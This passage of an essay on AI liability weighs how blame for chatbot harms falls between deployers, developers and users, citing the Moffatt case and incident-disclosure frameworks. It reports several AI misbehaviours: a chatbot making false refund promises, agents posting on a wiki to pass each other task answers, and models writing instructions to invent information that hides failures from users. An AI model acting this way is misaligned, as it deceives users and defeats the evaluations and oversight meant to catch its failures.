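The measure of blameworthiness shows why the ease of checking can't settle who is responsible. Suppose the shop puts up a banner warning that the chatbot makes false promises in 8% of conversations about refunds. The customer could cut her risk to 1% by reading the policy, at a cost of 2. If she doesn't, her degree of blameworthiness is 0.07 × 0.98 = 0.0686, slightly higher than the shop's 0.0665. Few people would blame her more than the shop, which brought in the chatbot, saves money by using it and knew how often it was wrong. The measure is based only on probabilities and costs. Friedenberg and Halpern acknowledge that the law may also consider how far each party departed from a legal norm.

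Asking users to check a system's output also does little good if the system interferes with checking. The concealment chatbot makes its false promises to customers who can't see the policy, so they can't check the promises against it. OpenAI's advice that ChatGPT is no substitute for professional medical care is reasonable. But if ChatGPT encouraged Wan to hide her plan from her doctors, as her parents allege, it weakened the safeguard that this advice depends on.

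It seems fair to expect users to check an AI system's answer when they have the skill and means to do so, and either a specific reason to doubt it or a professional duty to confirm it. A general disclaimer gives them little reason to doubt one answer more than another.

### Who knew what, and when

Each party's share of responsibility depends on what it knew, and records are often the best evidence of that. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative wrote to Moffatt that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and that the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. Moffatt had already flown by then, but if the chatbot had misled another passenger in the same way a year later, the airline could hardly have said that it didn't know about the problem.

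Suppose the shop in the approval case at first reasonably believes that 1.5% of refund conversations contain a false promise, and that a policy check would reduce this to 1%. At a cost of 5, the shop's degree of blameworthiness for skipping the check is 0.00475. Then its complaint log shows that the true rate is 8%. If the shop still skips the check, its degree of blameworthiness rises to 0.0665, 14 times as high, though the chatbot has not changed. If the shop passes the log to the developer, the developer can no longer claim ignorance either.

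Developers can also look for problems without waiting for complaints. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, on OpenAI's alignment blog, Sheahan (2026) writes that some failures appear only in real use, and describes how reasoning models can find them by analysing how users respond. A developer that can do this has a good excuse for missing a strange failure before release, but a weaker one if it continues for months afterwards.

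Careful record-keeping can count against a company. Google's alleged research into the dangers of its models helped Garcia's claim survive, and a company that had done no such research would have left less evidence of what it knew. Courts and critics can reduce the advantage of not investigating by judging a company on what it should have known or by holding missing evidence against it. In Moffatt's case, the tribunal held missing evidence against Air Canada on a small point: the airline produced no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, so the tribunal inferred that such evidence would not have helped its case.

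Until recently, a developer could know about its models' misbehaviour for a long time without disclosing it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents posted thousands of messages on a disused German wiki, partly to pass each other answers to their tasks. The posts began on 24 May 2026. Visits from OpenAI's network first appeared on 21 June, and the posting stopped the next day, so someone at the company had probably noticed by then. OpenAI acknowledged the episode on 5 September, a day after outside researchers published a report on it. The company said it had historically treated misalignment as a research question, to be written up in publications, and that neither it nor the industry had a standard for reporting such behaviour. The EU code of practice that OpenAI signed sets deadlines for reporting security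 breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the incident doesn't fit neatly into either category.

On 16 September 2026 OpenAI introduced a framework for disclosing incidents of misaligned model behaviour. Slashdot's *OpenAI Admits Six More Instances of AI Models Acting Deceptively* (2026) quotes CNN's report that the company will publish updates more often rather than group several incidents into one report. OpenAI described six kinds of misaligned behaviour from the previous six months. In one, during training, some instances of its GPT-5.6 Sol model wrote instructions to invent information in order to hide failures from the user.

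Such a disclosure gives later investigators a date by which the developer knew about a problem. If a shop that deploys a chatbot reads that a model has tried to hide failures from users, it also has a reason to check the chatbot's claims against its own records, and a weaker excuse if it doesn't. But the incidents OpenAI reported involved internal models during training and evaluation, so the shop could fairly reply that they were little evidence of how the product it bought would handle refund questions. OpenAI also decides what to report under its own framework.

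An industry-wide reporting system would need rules that no single company could set. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists the choices involved, including who reports to whom, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters can stay anonymous and what happens after a report. It covers events that could have caused harm as well as those that did. Anonymity would probably bring in more reports from people who fear blame, but it would make the reports less useful for establishing which company knew about a defect before a customer lost money.
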